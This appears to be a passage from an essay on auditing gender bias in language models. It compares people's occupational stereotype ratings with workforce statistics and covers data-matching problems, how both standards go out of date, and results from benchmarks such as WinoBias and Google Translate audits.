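The BLS counts workers in the United States, but people use language models all over the world, and women's share of an occupation can vary widely between countries. In the US, women were 41.7% of physicians in 2025, not counting surgeons, radiologists and emergency doctors, whereas in Latvia and Estonia they are about three quarters of all doctors. If 60% of the doctors in a model's output were women, that share would be well above the US figure and well below the Latvian and Estonian ones.

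Naming a country in the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did, determines which figures apply. But the audit then measures how a model behaves when it is told where the story takes place, which most users don't specify. An average over many countries, like the average for cleaners, may not describe any actual workforce. National statistical offices also sort jobs into different categories, so an auditor has to match jobs to categories again for each country.

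The best choice of workforce depends on whether the statistics serve as a diagnostic or a target. In diagnostic use, the relevant workforce is the one that the writers of the training text knew, so US figures are reasonable for a model trained mostly on American English, even if its users live in Delhi. In target use, the writers' location does not matter, and users in Delhi could fairly ask why the model should reproduce the American labor market.

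### What a head count leaves out

A workforce share describes everyone in an occupation, including people who entered it decades ago. In 2025, about a third of US secretaries and administrative assistants outside the legal, medical and executive categories were 55 or older. The share can therefore differ considerably from the share among people now joining the occupation. Women were 42.9% of US lawyers in 2025, for example, but have been the majority of law students since 2016. For a story about a lawyer's first week at work, the student figure would be a better guide. The BLS publishes a separate table of occupations by age, but it doesn't divide workers by sex, so an auditor can't use it to work out the share of women among young lawyers.

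The table also rarely separates ranks within an occupation. The row for lawyers, for example, includes both new recruits and heads of firms. Where the table does separate ranks, the share of women can differ greatly. Women were 43.7% of cooks but only 26.4% of chefs and head cooks. If a prompt asks for a "renowned" or "senior" member of a profession, the table usually has no figure for that group.

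The table also misses some people an everyday word covers. Gupta and Brown found no official category for babysitters, so they used childcare workers, who are 94% women, and acknowledged that "babysitter" may suggest a narrower role. A 14-year-old who looks after the neighbors' children is a typical babysitter but is too young for the survey. People who care for their own families without pay are not in it either, however many hours they work.

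Finally, the table has a column for women and treats everyone else as men. It has no figures for nonbinary people, so an auditor can't use it to judge how often a model should write nonbinary characters. Winogender includes sentences with "they", but there is no workforce percentage to compare the answers with. Some auditors leave nonbinary characters out of the calculation. A model that writes 40 women, 40 men and 20 nonbinary people then gets the same score as one that writes 50 women and 50 men.

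## How perceived and actual gender shares differ

People are fairly good at judging which occupations have more women than others, and their average estimate across a long list of jobs is also about right. Their main error is thinking that very male and very female jobs are more mixed than they are. An auditor who switches between stereotype ratings and workforce statistics will therefore tend to get similar results for the ranking of occupations and the average share of women, but can get very different results for carpenters or nurses.

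### Estimates and official figures for 290 roles

Garnham and colleagues looked for the actual share of women in each of the 422 English roles that the Sussex students had rated, and found figures for 290. They took most of these from employment tables by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). For roles missing from those tables, they used other government sources, academic papers and news reports. The roles without figures include spy, for which nobody publishes a count, and executioner, a job that no longer exists in Britain.

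Women's share of the 290 roles averaged 44% in the official figures and 43% in the students' ratings. Misersky and colleagues had attributed the low average rating to male stereotypes being stronger than female ones. But women made up only 47% of UK workers, and the list had slightly more roles held mostly by men, so the students' average may simply have been accurate.

The correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.755, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But many of the official figures described a different group from the one the students probably had in mind. The figure for zoologists covered all "biological scientists and biochemists". The word "manager" appeared in 1,336 job descriptions, which the ONS spreads over 121 categories. Garnham and colleagues marked a figure as questionable if its category was too broad or if the role fell into more than ten categories.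 The correlation was 0.849 for the 205 roles that passed and only 0.273 for the 85 that did not. Because they judged the figures without considering whether the students agreed with them, this is good evidence that poor matching makes people look more mistaken than they are.

*Gender representation begets gender representation* (Lourenco, Novick and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement with the BLS figures that most audits use. In the study, 96 US adults each estimated the share of women in 30 of 60 occupations, using a slider from 0% to 100%. The average estimates correlated with the actual shares at 0.891, but individual estimates correlated at only 0.639, after adjusting for the participants' gender and education. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, so a published perceived share is usually more accurate than any one contributor's belief.

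### The largest disagreements

For seven roles in the UK comparison, the perceived and official shares differed by more than 50 percentage points: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. The students overestimated the share of men each time. These gaps may not reflect strong male stereotypes, because Garnham and colleagues considered all the official figures except the one for barbers questionable. Two came from overly broad categories, and the other four were exactly 100% women.

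Shares of exactly 0% or 100% are common in these data and nearly always misleading. The ONS leaves out the number of men or women in a category when it is too small to estimate reliably, and Garnham and colleagues counted the missing number as zero. This produced 51 of the 53 shares of 0% or 100%. The other two, for admirals (all men) and synchronized swimmers (all women), came from other sources and were probably correct.

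Judging by the smallest number the ONS published, a missing number could be as high as 4,713. This hardly matters for electricians, because 4,713 women alongside 470,749 men would have made up only 1% of the total. But there were just 6,305 male shoemakers, so with 4,713 women the true share of women would be 43% instead of 0%.

The figure for barbers passed the researchers' checks, but it is doubtful too. The lowest average estimate for any of the 290 roles was 15% women, so a gap of more than 50 points means the official share of women among British barbers was above 65%, which is hard to believe. The likely explanation is that the UK classification puts barbers and hairdressers in one category. The students probably imagined someone who cuts men's hair, while most people in the category are women who work as hairdressers. If so, the students may have been right about barbers, and none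 of the seven gaps is a clear case of people being badly wrong.

On this list, the jobs where perceived and official shares differed most were mainly ones with bad official figures. This is a problem for auditors, because testing a model on such jobs is the obvious way to find out whether it follows people's beliefs or the workforce. A model that made most of its butlers men would have seemed to follow a stereotype and contradict the workforce data, when the official figure for butlers was actually missing.

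People misjudge the gender shares of particular jobs, sometimes by overestimating the share of women. *Overestimating women's representation in medicine* (2022) surveyed medical professionals, who tended to overestimate the share of women among consultants (senior hospital doctors) and general practitioners. This was largely true even of respondents who worked in the area of medicine they were estimating.

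### Estimates are less extreme than the facts

A high correlation does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate, so Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, fitted a line to the 205 roles with acceptable data. In percentages, it is

perceived share = 24.2 + 0.479 × official share

When the official share rises by 10 points, the perceived share rises by slightly less than 5. The line predicts an estimate of 24% women for a job with no women and 72% for a job with no men. Estimates are about right for jobs with 46% women, too high for jobs with fewer women and too low for jobs with more.

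Part of this is an effect of the missing numbers, because the 205 roles still included the 51 with false or doubtful shares of 0% and 100%. Without them, the equation becomes

perceived share = 21.4 + 0.564 × official share

The estimates are still a good deal less extreme than the official figures.

The 2015 paper seems to show the opposite, but almost certainly because it printed two standard deviations the wrong way round. It gives a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out numbers are, of 0.17 for the official shares and 0.30 for the students' estimates, which would mean the students greatly exaggerated the differences between jobs. But the official shares ran from 0 to 1 and the estimates only from 0.15 to 0.84. Of the 290 official shares, 53 were exactly 0 or 1, at least 0.44 away from the average of 0.44. Even if all the others had been exactly average, the standard deviation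 would have been about 0.19, so 0.17 is impossible. Swapping the two numbers also makes them fit the later equation. The slope of such a line equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the official shares, and 0.849 × 0.17 / 0.30 is 0.48.

Other studies also found that people underestimate how divided the workforce is by gender. McCauley, Thangavelu and Rozin (1988) asked high school students, college students, rail commuters and others to estimate the percentages of men and women in various occupations. Their estimates were consistently closer to equal than the US census figures. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's review of 57 studies. People correctly identified which gender was higher on a characteristic about 85% of the time. They tended to underestimate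 gender differences in who does which job but overestimate those in personality and social attitudes.

### A theory that predicts exaggeration

These results are surprising given an influential theory. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) proposed a mathematical version of the idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth", meaning that they exaggerate real differences between groups. According to the theory, when people think about a group, they first think of whatever is more common in that group than elsewhere. For example, many people picture Florida's residents as elderly. Only about 17% of them are over 65, but that is the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country.

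To apply the model to an occupation, let p be the actual share of women in it and q the share of women in whatever group people compare it with, such as the whole workforce. In one version of the model, people believe that the share of women is

p(p/q)^θ / [p(p/q)^θ + (1 − p)((1 − p)/(1 − q))^θ]

The higher the weight θ (theta), the more people exaggerate. If it is 0, their beliefs are accurate.

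US chief executives are a convenient example, because women hold 33% of those jobs and 47% of all jobs. With a weight of 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. Women are less common among chief executives than in the workforce, so their share shrinks: 33 × (33/47) = 23.2.
2. Men are more common, so their share grows: 67 × (67/53) = 84.7.
3. The two numbers no longer add up to 100, so divide the first by their sum: 23.2 / (23.2 + 84.7), or about 21%.

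People would therefore believe that about 21% of chief executives are women, when the true figure is 33%.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If people compared chief executives with human resources managers, 79.6% of whom are women, the model predicts they would believe that only 6% of chief executives are women. If they compared them with construction managers, 8.5% of whom are women, the predicted belief would be 72%. Bordalo and colleagues consider this dependence on context a distinctive prediction of their theory and confirmed it in a laboratory experiment with groups of everyday objects. For a survey that shows raters hundreds of roles in random order, the whole workforce seems the most natural comparison.

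The table compares the model's predictions with the average estimates predicted by Gygax and colleagues' second equation, which leaves out the doubtful shares.

| Actual share of women | Belief predicted by the kernel-of-truth model (weight 1) | Average estimate predicted from the UK ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 27% |
| 33% | 21% | 40% |
| 47% | 47% | 48% |
| 70% | 86% | 61% |
| 90% | 99% | 72% |

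Both columns have the kernel of truth, since people believe there are more women in the jobs that actually have more women. But the model predicts beliefs that are more extreme than the actual shares, while the ratings are less extreme. A smaller weight would bring the model's estimates closer to the actual shares, but no weight above 0 can make them less extreme than those shares.

Bordalo and colleagues did not test their model on occupations. Their main evidence from outside the laboratory concerns political beliefs in the United States, where people exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans. They acknowledge that some earlier studies found beliefs about gender to be roughly accurate, while others found exaggeration.

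### Is the rating scale to blame?

Some of the students may have avoided the two ends of the scale, which could hide exaggerated beliefs but would explain at most part of the difference. If every student moved one step in from the end, an all-male job would get an average estimate of 10% women, but the two equations predict 24% and 21%. Gygax and colleagues also conclude that the scale is not a full explanation, although they put the predicted estimate for an all-male job at 89% men. With that figure, a single step on the scale would account for nearly all of the gap. Their own equations give 76% and 79% men, which support their conclusion better than the 89% figure does.

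Guessing could account for some of the rest. Suppose that a job has 10% women, that students who know something about it have the exaggerated belief in the table and choose 10%, and that the others guess at random, averaging 50%. More than four in ten students would have to be guessing to raise the overall average to 27%. That is conceivable for an obscure job but not for plumbers or nurses. McCauley and colleagues also found errors in the same direction with different people and a different questionnaire, which the scale can't explain. For explicit estimates of who does which job, the evidence is against the kernel-of-truth model's prediction of exaggeration.

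The model may do better at describing what people imagine when nobody asks them for a number. Gygax and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a car accident kills a father and injures his son. At the hospital, a surgeon sees the boy and says that the boy is their son. In a 2006 experiment, many people could not solve the riddle because it did not occur to them that the surgeon could be the boy's mother. Some tried to reject the statement that the surgeon was the boy's parent. Most of them presumably knew that some surgeons are women, and might have given a reasonable percentage in a survey, but they didn't use that knowledge when they pictured the scene.

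A language model learns from text in which writers imagine individual people far more often than they estimate percentages. If its stories contain almost no female surgeons while survey participants estimate that 30% of surgeons are women (an invented figure), the model may still have learned a human stereotype, the one that readers of the riddle show, which is more extreme than the survey ratings.

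### Why beliefs and employment agree

The simplest explanation for the high correlations is that people notice which jobs men and women do. They meet nurses and electricians and see them on television, though few read employment statistics. Gygax and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish this, because beliefs could also influence employment, or something else could influence both.

Gygax and colleagues use mathematics to illustrate how a prejudice could affect both the actual share of women in an occupation and people's estimates of it. In many cultures, people think that women have less mathematical ability than men. That belief could discourage girls from careers in mathematics and also lead survey participants to estimate that few mathematicians are women. The estimates would then be accurate partly because of the prejudice. Gygax and colleagues think it unlikely that raters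 just reported who ought to do each job, since the instructions told them not to.

There is evidence that stereotypes and actual gender shares influence each other. Koenig and Eagly argue in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* that people form stereotypes by observing the roles in which they see different groups. For example, someone who mostly sees women in caring jobs may conclude that women are caring by nature. Lourenco and colleagues studied the other direction by showing people invented job advertisements that varied the stated numbers of men and women already employed. Women, in particular, were more interested in jobs with more women and expected to fit in better there. The participants were reacting to imaginary jobs rather than making career decisions, but their reactions suggest how a belief that few women do a job could help keep the number of women low.

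According to *Gender at Work Across Nations*, Cejka and Eagly (1999) showed that people's beliefs about whether success in an occupation takes stereotypically masculine or feminine qualities predicted how they thought men and women were distributed across occupations. The influence could run in either direction. People could infer that nursing takes warmth because they see women doing it, or expect nurses to be women because they think nursing takes warmth.

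A model can match workforce statistics and still stereotype. If the gender shares of its characters match the workforce exactly, it might have learned neutral facts about employment, or it might have learned ideas about what women are good at that helped produce those facts. The percentages would be the same either way, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as whether the model describes male and female nurses differently or gives boys and girls different career advice.

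### Can workforce shares be used to choose test words?

Researchers who need a few stereotypically male and female occupations for an experiment could choose them from employment tables instead of running a survey. Whether this works depends on what else people associate with jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women.

*Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* (Kim, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) used 36 occupations in three equal groups, with average perceived shares of 21%, 50% and 78% women. Thirty New Zealanders listed qualities that someone in a given occupation should have. Another 132 people rated how important 67 of these qualities were for one occupation from each group. The ratings differed between groups for 38 of the qualities. People thought being caring, kind and helpful mattered most in the female-dominated jobs, and being strong and tough in the male-dominated ones. The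 ratings did not clearly differ for the other 29, some of which have no obvious connection to gender.

Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers can use gender shares to choose stereotyped occupations, as long as they accept that the shares reflect only part of what people associate with the jobs. Researchers also cannot tell from a share why people think of a job as female. People may consider it especially suitable for women, or just unsuitable for men.

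The study chose its occupations by perceived shares, so it supports the use of workforce shares only to the extent that the two agree. They usually agree at the extremes, but workforce shares are a much weaker guide to perceived shares in the middle. If the corrected standard deviations also hold for the 205 roles with acceptable data, perceived shares typically fall about 9 points above or below the fitted line. A job with equal numbers of men and women could then easily have a perceived share of 40% or 57%, and a researcher would need a survey to measure it.

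## How ratings and statistics go out of date

Stereotype ratings and workforce shares go out of date for different reasons. A workforce share is outdated once the mix of women and men in the job has changed, whereas a stereotype rating is outdated once people's beliefs about the job have changed, which may happen long after the workforce changes, or never. The number of female lawyers has risen greatly since 1975, but a rating of lawyers from that year is outdated only if people have also come to think of lawyers differently.

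The table lists the four possibilities. Old ratings are "accurate" if they still describe what people believe, and old statistics are "accurate" if they still describe who does the job.

| | Workforce unchanged | Workforce changed |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs unchanged | Ratings and statistics both still accurate | Ratings still accurate, statistics outdated |
| Beliefs changed | Ratings outdated, statistics still accurate | Both outdated |

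The top right cell is the most likely to mislead an auditor. Suppose most pharmacists used to be men and most are now women, but people still picture a pharmacist as a man. An auditor who replaces the old ratings with new employment figures will have the correct head count but will no longer be measuring the stereotype. The bottom left cell is also possible. A popular television series about female engineers could change what people expect of engineers before any employer hires more women.

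### Repeats of the 1975 survey

Two studies compared later ratings with Shinar's. Beggs and Doolittle had 142 students rate the same 129 occupations, and compared the average ratings with the percentage of women in each occupation in 1975 and 1988. They concluded that people still saw occupations as masculine or feminine, but that these views might not be based on the actual percentages. The other study, *Effects of demographic, experiential, and attitudinal factors on occupational sex stereotypes*, found that its 366 students' ratings differed significantly from Shinar's, and that women's views had shifted more than men's.

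Both results can be true, although the first suggests stability and the second suggests change. Beggs and Doolittle found the same kind of continuum, with occupations spread between masculine and feminine, and that pattern can persist while the average ratings change. In this invented example, ratings run from 1 (completely feminine) to 7 (completely masculine).

| Occupation | First survey | Later survey |
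|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Lawyer | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Pharmacist | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Nurse | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The occupations are in the same order in both surveys, so an auditor who measures rank agreement could use either. The percentages differ, however. With the conversion formula that Chen and colleagues used, lawyers go from 80% male to 65% male, so a model that makes 70% of its lawyers men would have too few men by the first figure and too many by the second.

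The simplest way to reconcile the two studies' results is that the order of occupations stayed stable while the averages differed moderately, but the studies do not prove this. A continuum could also persist if some occupations swapped places, and a statistically significant difference may be small, since a survey with hundreds of raters can detect modest changes.

The finding about women also affects comparisons between old and new ratings. If women's views have moved further than men's, a new survey with a higher proportion of female raters will exaggerate the change in public opinion. This is a risk with published lists, because most of the Sussex raters were women.

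In the study of 366 students, how long students had worked with female managers also helped to predict their ratings. Perhaps people revise their expectations when they meet women in a role, in which case a change in the workforce would gradually change beliefs. But the study can't establish this, because students who already had less traditional views may have been more willing to work for women.

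The high correlations that later surveys found between perceived and official shares need not contradict Beggs and Doolittle's doubts about the role of actual percentages. A correlation at one point in time shows only that people know which jobs have more women, not that they notice when a job changes. Carpenters and nurses stay at opposite ends of the list year after year, and jobs like these can keep the correlation high even if people's beliefs about lawyers are decades old. A better test would check whether people came to see the occupations that gained the most women as more feminine.

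Haines, Deaux and Lofaro (2016) covered a longer period in *The Times They Are a-Changing … or Are They Not?* They asked people in 2014 how likely a typical man or woman was to have various traits, roles, occupations and physical features, and compared the answers with data from the early 1980s. Stereotypes about occupations were broadly stable, although women had entered many professions in the meantime. This is the best evidence that beliefs can stay the same while the workforce changes.

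Haines and colleagues asked how likely a woman is to have a certain job, not how likely someone in that job is to be a woman, so their ratings do not translate directly into perceived shares of women in each job. The two probabilities can be very different. Women were 20.3% of US software developers in 2025, but only about 0.6% of employed women were software developers, compared with 2.1% of employed men.

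Some surveys from the 2020s measure current beliefs. In one, Lourenco and colleagues asked US adults about 60 occupations, and the average estimates closely followed recent employment figures, which shows that beliefs have not fallen far behind employment. These surveys did not repeat an older one with the same list and question, so they can't show how much beliefs have changed. For an audit of a current model, a recent list like this is still safer than an old one whose accuracy nobody has checked.

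### Fifty years of change in the workforce

Women were 38.0% of the US labor force in 1970, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Their share rose to 42.6% in 1980, 45.7% in 1990 and 46.8% in 2000, then barely changed, reaching 47.2% in the figures for 2006 to 2010. It grew fastest in the 1970s, the decade when Shinar published the original ratings.

Individual occupations changed by very different amounts. The table compares figures for 1970 with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025. The 1970 figure for lawyers is a census figure from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, a US research organization. The other 1970 figures come from a list in the Door County Pulse, a Wisconsin newspaper.

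| Occupation | Women in 1970 | Women in 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 12.1% | 62.7% | +50.6 |
| Lawyers | 4.9% | 42.9% | +38.0 |
| Accountants | 24.6% | 59.1% | +34.5 |
| Physicians and surgeons | 9.7% | about 40% | about +31 |
| Police officers | 3.7% | 16.4% | +12.7 |
| Registered nurses | 97.3% | 87.3% | −10.0 |
| Computer programmers | 24.2% | 18.5% | −5.7 |

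The newspaper gives the same figure, 9.7%, for physicians and for lawyers and judges. The institute also reports 9.7% for doctors but 4.9% for lawyers, so the newspaper probably repeated the 9.7% by mistake. The 2025 figure for physicians and surgeons combines two rows of the BLS table and leaves out radiologists and emergency doctors, for whom there are no published percentages.

Nursing and programming changed the least, in that most nurses are still women and most programmers are still men. Men's share of nurses has nevertheless grown from 2.7% to 12.7%. The BLS now classifies far more people as software developers than as programmers, but using the figure for developers instead would make little difference, since about a fifth of developers are women.

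More recent data have a similar pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau found that the gender makeup of strongly male and strongly female occupations changed little between 2000 and 2006–2010, while women's share of dentists, veterinarians, pharmacists and physicians grew. The American Institute for Boys and Men, which looked at workers aged 25 to 54 over fifty years, also found large shifts in some occupations and almost none in others.

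An old workforce table can therefore be accurate for nurses but far off for pharmacists. The order of the occupations can also change. Of the 21 pairs among the seven occupations above, 16 are in the same order in both years and 5 are reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.52. Programmers account for three of the reversals, because pharmacists, physicians and lawyers all overtook them. The two years would probably agree better on a longer list, since this one deliberately includes occupations that changed a great deal.

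An auditor can also use these changes to decide which old ratings to recheck first. Kennison and Trofe, for example, published their ratings in 2003. Women were 26.8% of US physicians and surgeons in 2000 and 32.4% in 2010, according to census figures from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, and are about 40% now. People have had a reason to change their beliefs about doctors since those ratings, but very little reason to change their beliefs about carpenters. Asking a new group of people about the 20 or 30 occupations that have changed most would be cheap.

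Statisticians also change the occupational categories, which complicates comparisons over long periods. *Occupational reclassification and changes in distribution by gender* (1984), an article published by the BLS, describes how the 1980 census divided occupations differently from the 1970 census. People in the old accountant category ended up in five new categories, including one for financial managers.

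Suppose an old category contains 1,000 accountants, 250 of them women, and statisticians move 200 of the men to a new category for financial managers. Women's share of accountants rises from 25% to 31% (250 out of 800), although nobody has changed jobs.

To separate such effects from real change, the researchers used a sample of 1970 census records that coders had classified under both systems. This let them work out the makeup of the 1970 workforce in the 1980 categories and compare the same categories over time. The American Institute for Boys and Men used a set of occupation codes designed to be consistent over time. The table above has no such correction, so its smaller changes are uncertain, though reclassification is very unlikely to explain a rise of 51 points among pharmacists.

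### Old text and old workforces

The age of a standard matters in another way when an auditor tests a language model, because the model's training text has an age too. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* offers evidence about how writing from different periods connects occupations with women and men. Garg and colleagues used nine sets of word embeddings, each of which a program had learned from American texts of a single decade of the 20th century. They scored each occupation in three steps:

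1. Average the embeddings of a list of words for women, and do the same for words for men.
2. Measure how far the occupation's embedding is from each average.
3. Subtract one distance from the other.

A score of zero means the occupation is equally close to both groups of words, and a positive score means it is closer to the words for women.

The researchers compared the scores with census data and found that, in every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with a higher share of women tended to be closer to the words for women. The relationship changed little over that time, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce of about 12% women in any decade. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the occupations moved closer, on average, to the words for women as women's share of the jobs rose.

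The correlations within each decade are weaker evidence than they seem that writing changed along with the workforce. If the ranking of occupations by their share of women changes slowly, text from the 1980s would correlate with the workforce of the 1980s even if its writers still had the 1950s in mind. The change in the average score is better evidence. But an average can't show whether the gender associations of pharmacists changed when the share of women among them did, and the change could have had other causes, since many other things about American life changed over the same decades.

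Garg and colleagues also tested whether old text reflects old beliefs. Other researchers had collected ratings in 1977 and 1990 of how strongly people associated 230 adjectives with women or men. Garg and colleagues compared these ratings with text from the 1970s and 1990s, and found that they correlated significantly with the text of the matching decade.

If text preserves the gender associations of its time, a model trained on text from many decades will learn a mixture of them. If half of the passages about pharmacists dated from 1970 and half from 2025, and each half perfectly reflected the workforce of its year, the average would be 37% women. A model that matched this average would be 25 points below the latest official figure, even though no writer had been wrong about the profession. Real training data probably contain a much larger share of recent text, but few auditors know the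 proportions.

For diagnostic use, workforce figures from the years when people wrote the training text would be a fairer comparison than the newest ones. An auditor who doesn't know those years could try tables from several different years. If the model's output fits the 1990 workforce much better than the current one, old text is a plausible explanation. Someone who wants the pharmacists a model describes to resemble today's workforce still needs today's figures.

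The age of the text could also affect comparisons between ratings and statistics. In a separate analysis of embeddings learned from Google News articles, Garg and colleagues found that crowdsourced stereotype ratings explained 66% of the variation in the occupations' gender scores, while women's workforce shares explained 41%. When they included both in one statistical model, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the workforce shares no longer clearly did. When people rated an occupation as more female than its workforce share would suggest, its score in the embeddings tended to be more female than that share would suggest too (a correlation of 0.65).

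The researchers concluded that the text is closer to human stereotypes than to actual employment. Part of the difference could come from mismatched dates, because the articles were written over several years and the workforce shares were for 2015 alone. People's beliefs also form over many years, so both the beliefs and the text might resemble an earlier workforce. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, though, since news articles from the internet era are fairly recent and most occupations' shares had changed little in that time.

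### Workforce figures fixed in a benchmark

The BLS updates its table every year, but a benchmark built from it usually keeps its original figures. WinoBias still has the percentages that Zhao and colleagues took from 2017 data. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* later matched the same 40 occupations to figures for 2023, so the old percentages can be checked against newer ones.

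The figures are mostly still accurate. Half of the occupations differ by about 3 percentage points or less, and 38 of the 40 are on the same side of 50% as before. Only "attendant" and "housekeeper" move from the female group to the male one. The table shows these two and several others that were near 50% or changed noticeably. If an occupation has no row of its own in the 2025 statistics, the last column names the row used instead.

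| Occupation | Women, as printed in WinoBias | Women, 2023 match | Women, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 35% | 39.5% | 42.9% |
| Cook | 38% | 39.8% | 43.7% |
| Physician | 38% | 45.5% | 41.7% (other physicians) |
| Salesperson | 48% | 48.1% | 47.0% (retail salespersons) |
| Editor | 52% | 56.6% | 63.2% |
| Accountant | 61% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| Writer | 63% | 53.8% | 66.8% |
| Attendant | 76% | 43.9% | 74.1% (flight attendants) |
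| Housekeeper | 89% | 42.1% | 86.4% (maids and housekeeping cleaners) |

The two reversals come from how the words were matched to occupations, not from change over time. For "attendant", the 2023 match combined flight attendants with people who work in car parks, cafeterias and places of entertainment. According to the study, flight attendants alone would be mostly women. For "housekeeper", the match was a broad category that includes landscapers. With the narrower rows in the last column, both words return to the female group.

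None of the WinoBias occupations that have an obvious row of their own in the workforce statistics, such as lawyers, cashiers and librarians, had crossed 50% women by 2025. So far, the labels have changed more because of how researchers match words to categories than because of eight years of change in the workforce.

Lawyers may be the first occupation to cross 50% women because of a real change in the workforce. Women's share of the occupation rose by about 8 points between the WinoBias figure and 2025, and at that pace it would pass 50% in about 2032. The share among salespeople is closer to 50% but has hardly changed.

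Updating the figures every year would also cause problems. The recorded share of women among writers went from 63% to 53.8% and then to 66.8%. Women's real share is unlikely to have risen by 13 points in two years, and the category covers only 234,000 workers, so much of the swing is probably sampling error. In an occupation closer to 50%, a swing of that size could change the label one year and back the next. An average over several years would be more reliable.

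Changes in the percentages can affect an audit that uses them directly, even if every label stays the same. For example, the percentage for lawyers was 8 points below that for managers in the WinoBias list and is now about a point above it. This reverses their order, so an auditor who measures rank agreement should use figures from a suitable year.

Over a longer period, the labels do change. A WinoBias built from 1970 figures would have put accountants in the male group, and they are in the female group now. But if women's share of lawyers rises from 49.9% to 50.1% in a year, an updated WinoBias would count "she" as the stereotypical pronoun for a lawyer, even though people would picture lawyers as they had the year before.

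## What audits found when they used both standards

Four audits each compared a system's output with both people's stereotype ratings and workforce statistics. Three found the system closer to the ratings, and one found it closer to the statistics. The differences are mostly small, and some come from how the researchers set up the comparison rather than from what the system had learned. Models that write stories can rank occupations by gender much as people do, but include so many women that the overall share of women is closer to the workforce statistics.

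### Tests that force a choice

The earliest of the four audits tested how Google Translate handles Hungarian's genderless pronoun, "ő", in sentences such as "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor"). In April 2020, Farkas and Németh translated 742 such sentences, one for each occupation. They used the document translation function, which still gave one pronoun per sentence after Google began offering both for single sentences.

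A translator that gives one pronoun per job can't reproduce a 60:40 split, so the researchers compared Google Translate with the best possible one-pronoun translator, which always picks the majority gender. They counted every other choice as wrong and scored how bad it was. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women. Google Translate chose "he", which misrepresents that 73%, while "she" would misrepresent only 27%. The extra error is 46 points, or 1.7 times the unavoidable 27.

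Google Translate's training text could have come from Hungary or the United States, so the researchers used statistics from both countries. Google Translate chose the wrong pronoun for 35% of the occupations according to the 2011 Hungarian census, and for 44% of the job categories according to US figures for the same year. Most of the errors used "he" for jobs done mostly by women. By the Hungarian figures, the program wrote "he" for 67% of the jobs that should have had "she", and "she" for 14% of those that should have had "he".

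Farkas and Németh also surveyed Hungarian adults about 100 of the occupations. Google Translate was wrong about 20 of these jobs according to the survey and 30 according to the census. They concluded that the translations were closer to people's perceptions than to employment statistics.

Google Translate's tendency to write "he" could explain this result. The published error rates imply that the survey's respondents saw 66 of the 100 occupations as masculine and 34 as feminine. The researchers had tried to include equal numbers of mostly male and mostly female jobs, so about 50 would fall in each group by census figures. The table compares Google Translate with a program that always writes "he".

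| | Wrong according to the survey | Wrong according to the census |
|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 34 | about 50 |
| Google Translate | 20 | 30 |
| Improvement | 14 | about 20 |

The crude program seems much closer to people's beliefs than to the workforce, although it has no information about any job. Google Translate improves on it more when both are compared with the census than with the survey. What Google Translate had learned about particular jobs therefore fits the census at least as well as the survey.

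The pronoun test by Kotek and colleagues avoids this problem, because half of its sentences contain "she" and half contain "he". The sentences were ambiguous, but the four models, all released in 2023, pointed this out only 5% of the time. Otherwise they picked a worker, and they were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female one when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male one when it was "he". When the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97% to 99% of the time, so they could go against the stereotype when the sentence gave them a reason to.

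The researchers then calculated how often the models chose each occupation and compared the order with both standards:

| Pronoun | Kendall's tau with ratings | Kendall's tau with BLS figures |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "She" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The ratings fit better for both pronouns, but the difference for "she" is tiny. The test's 15 sentence patterns contain 30 occupations, which form 435 pairs. If there are no ties, the difference of 0.03 for "she" means that the ratings match the models' order for only six or seven more pairs than the BLS figures do. For "he", the difference is about 37 pairs.

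Even a count of 30 occupations overstates the evidence, because a model that picks the nurse more often necessarily picks the doctor less often. The test therefore provides closer to 15 independent observations. Each job's figure also depends on the job it is paired with. In 2025, women made up 87.3% of US registered nurses and 41.7% of the group that includes most US physicians. If both workers were equally likely to be late, the chance that "she" is the nurse, based only on these shares, would be 68% (87.3 / (87.3 + 41.7)). If the doctor had phoned a carpenter instead, "she" would, by the same reasoning, almost certainly be the doctor.

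Kotek and colleagues chose occupations by their stereotype ratings, always pairing a job rated as male with one rated as female. This probably favors the ratings a little, because it leaves out jobs that people rate as neutral but that are held mostly by one sex. For those jobs, the workforce figures might have predicted the models' choices when the ratings could not.

The advantage is likely to be small, though, because the two standards agree so well that jobs with extreme ratings usually have extreme workforce shares too. Suppose that across all occupations a model's choices correlate at 0.7 with each standard, and that the standards correlate at 0.8 with each other. If a researcher picks occupations whose ratings are twice as spread out as those of all occupations, and the relationships are linear, the model's correlations with the two standards rise almost equally, to 0.891 for the ratings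 and 0.886 for the workforce shares.

The ratings have another, probably more important advantage, which is that people rated the words themselves, such as "doctor", while each workforce figure describes an official job category that may not match the word well. A few bad matches among 30 occupations would lower the tau for the workforce figures, regardless of what the models had learned.

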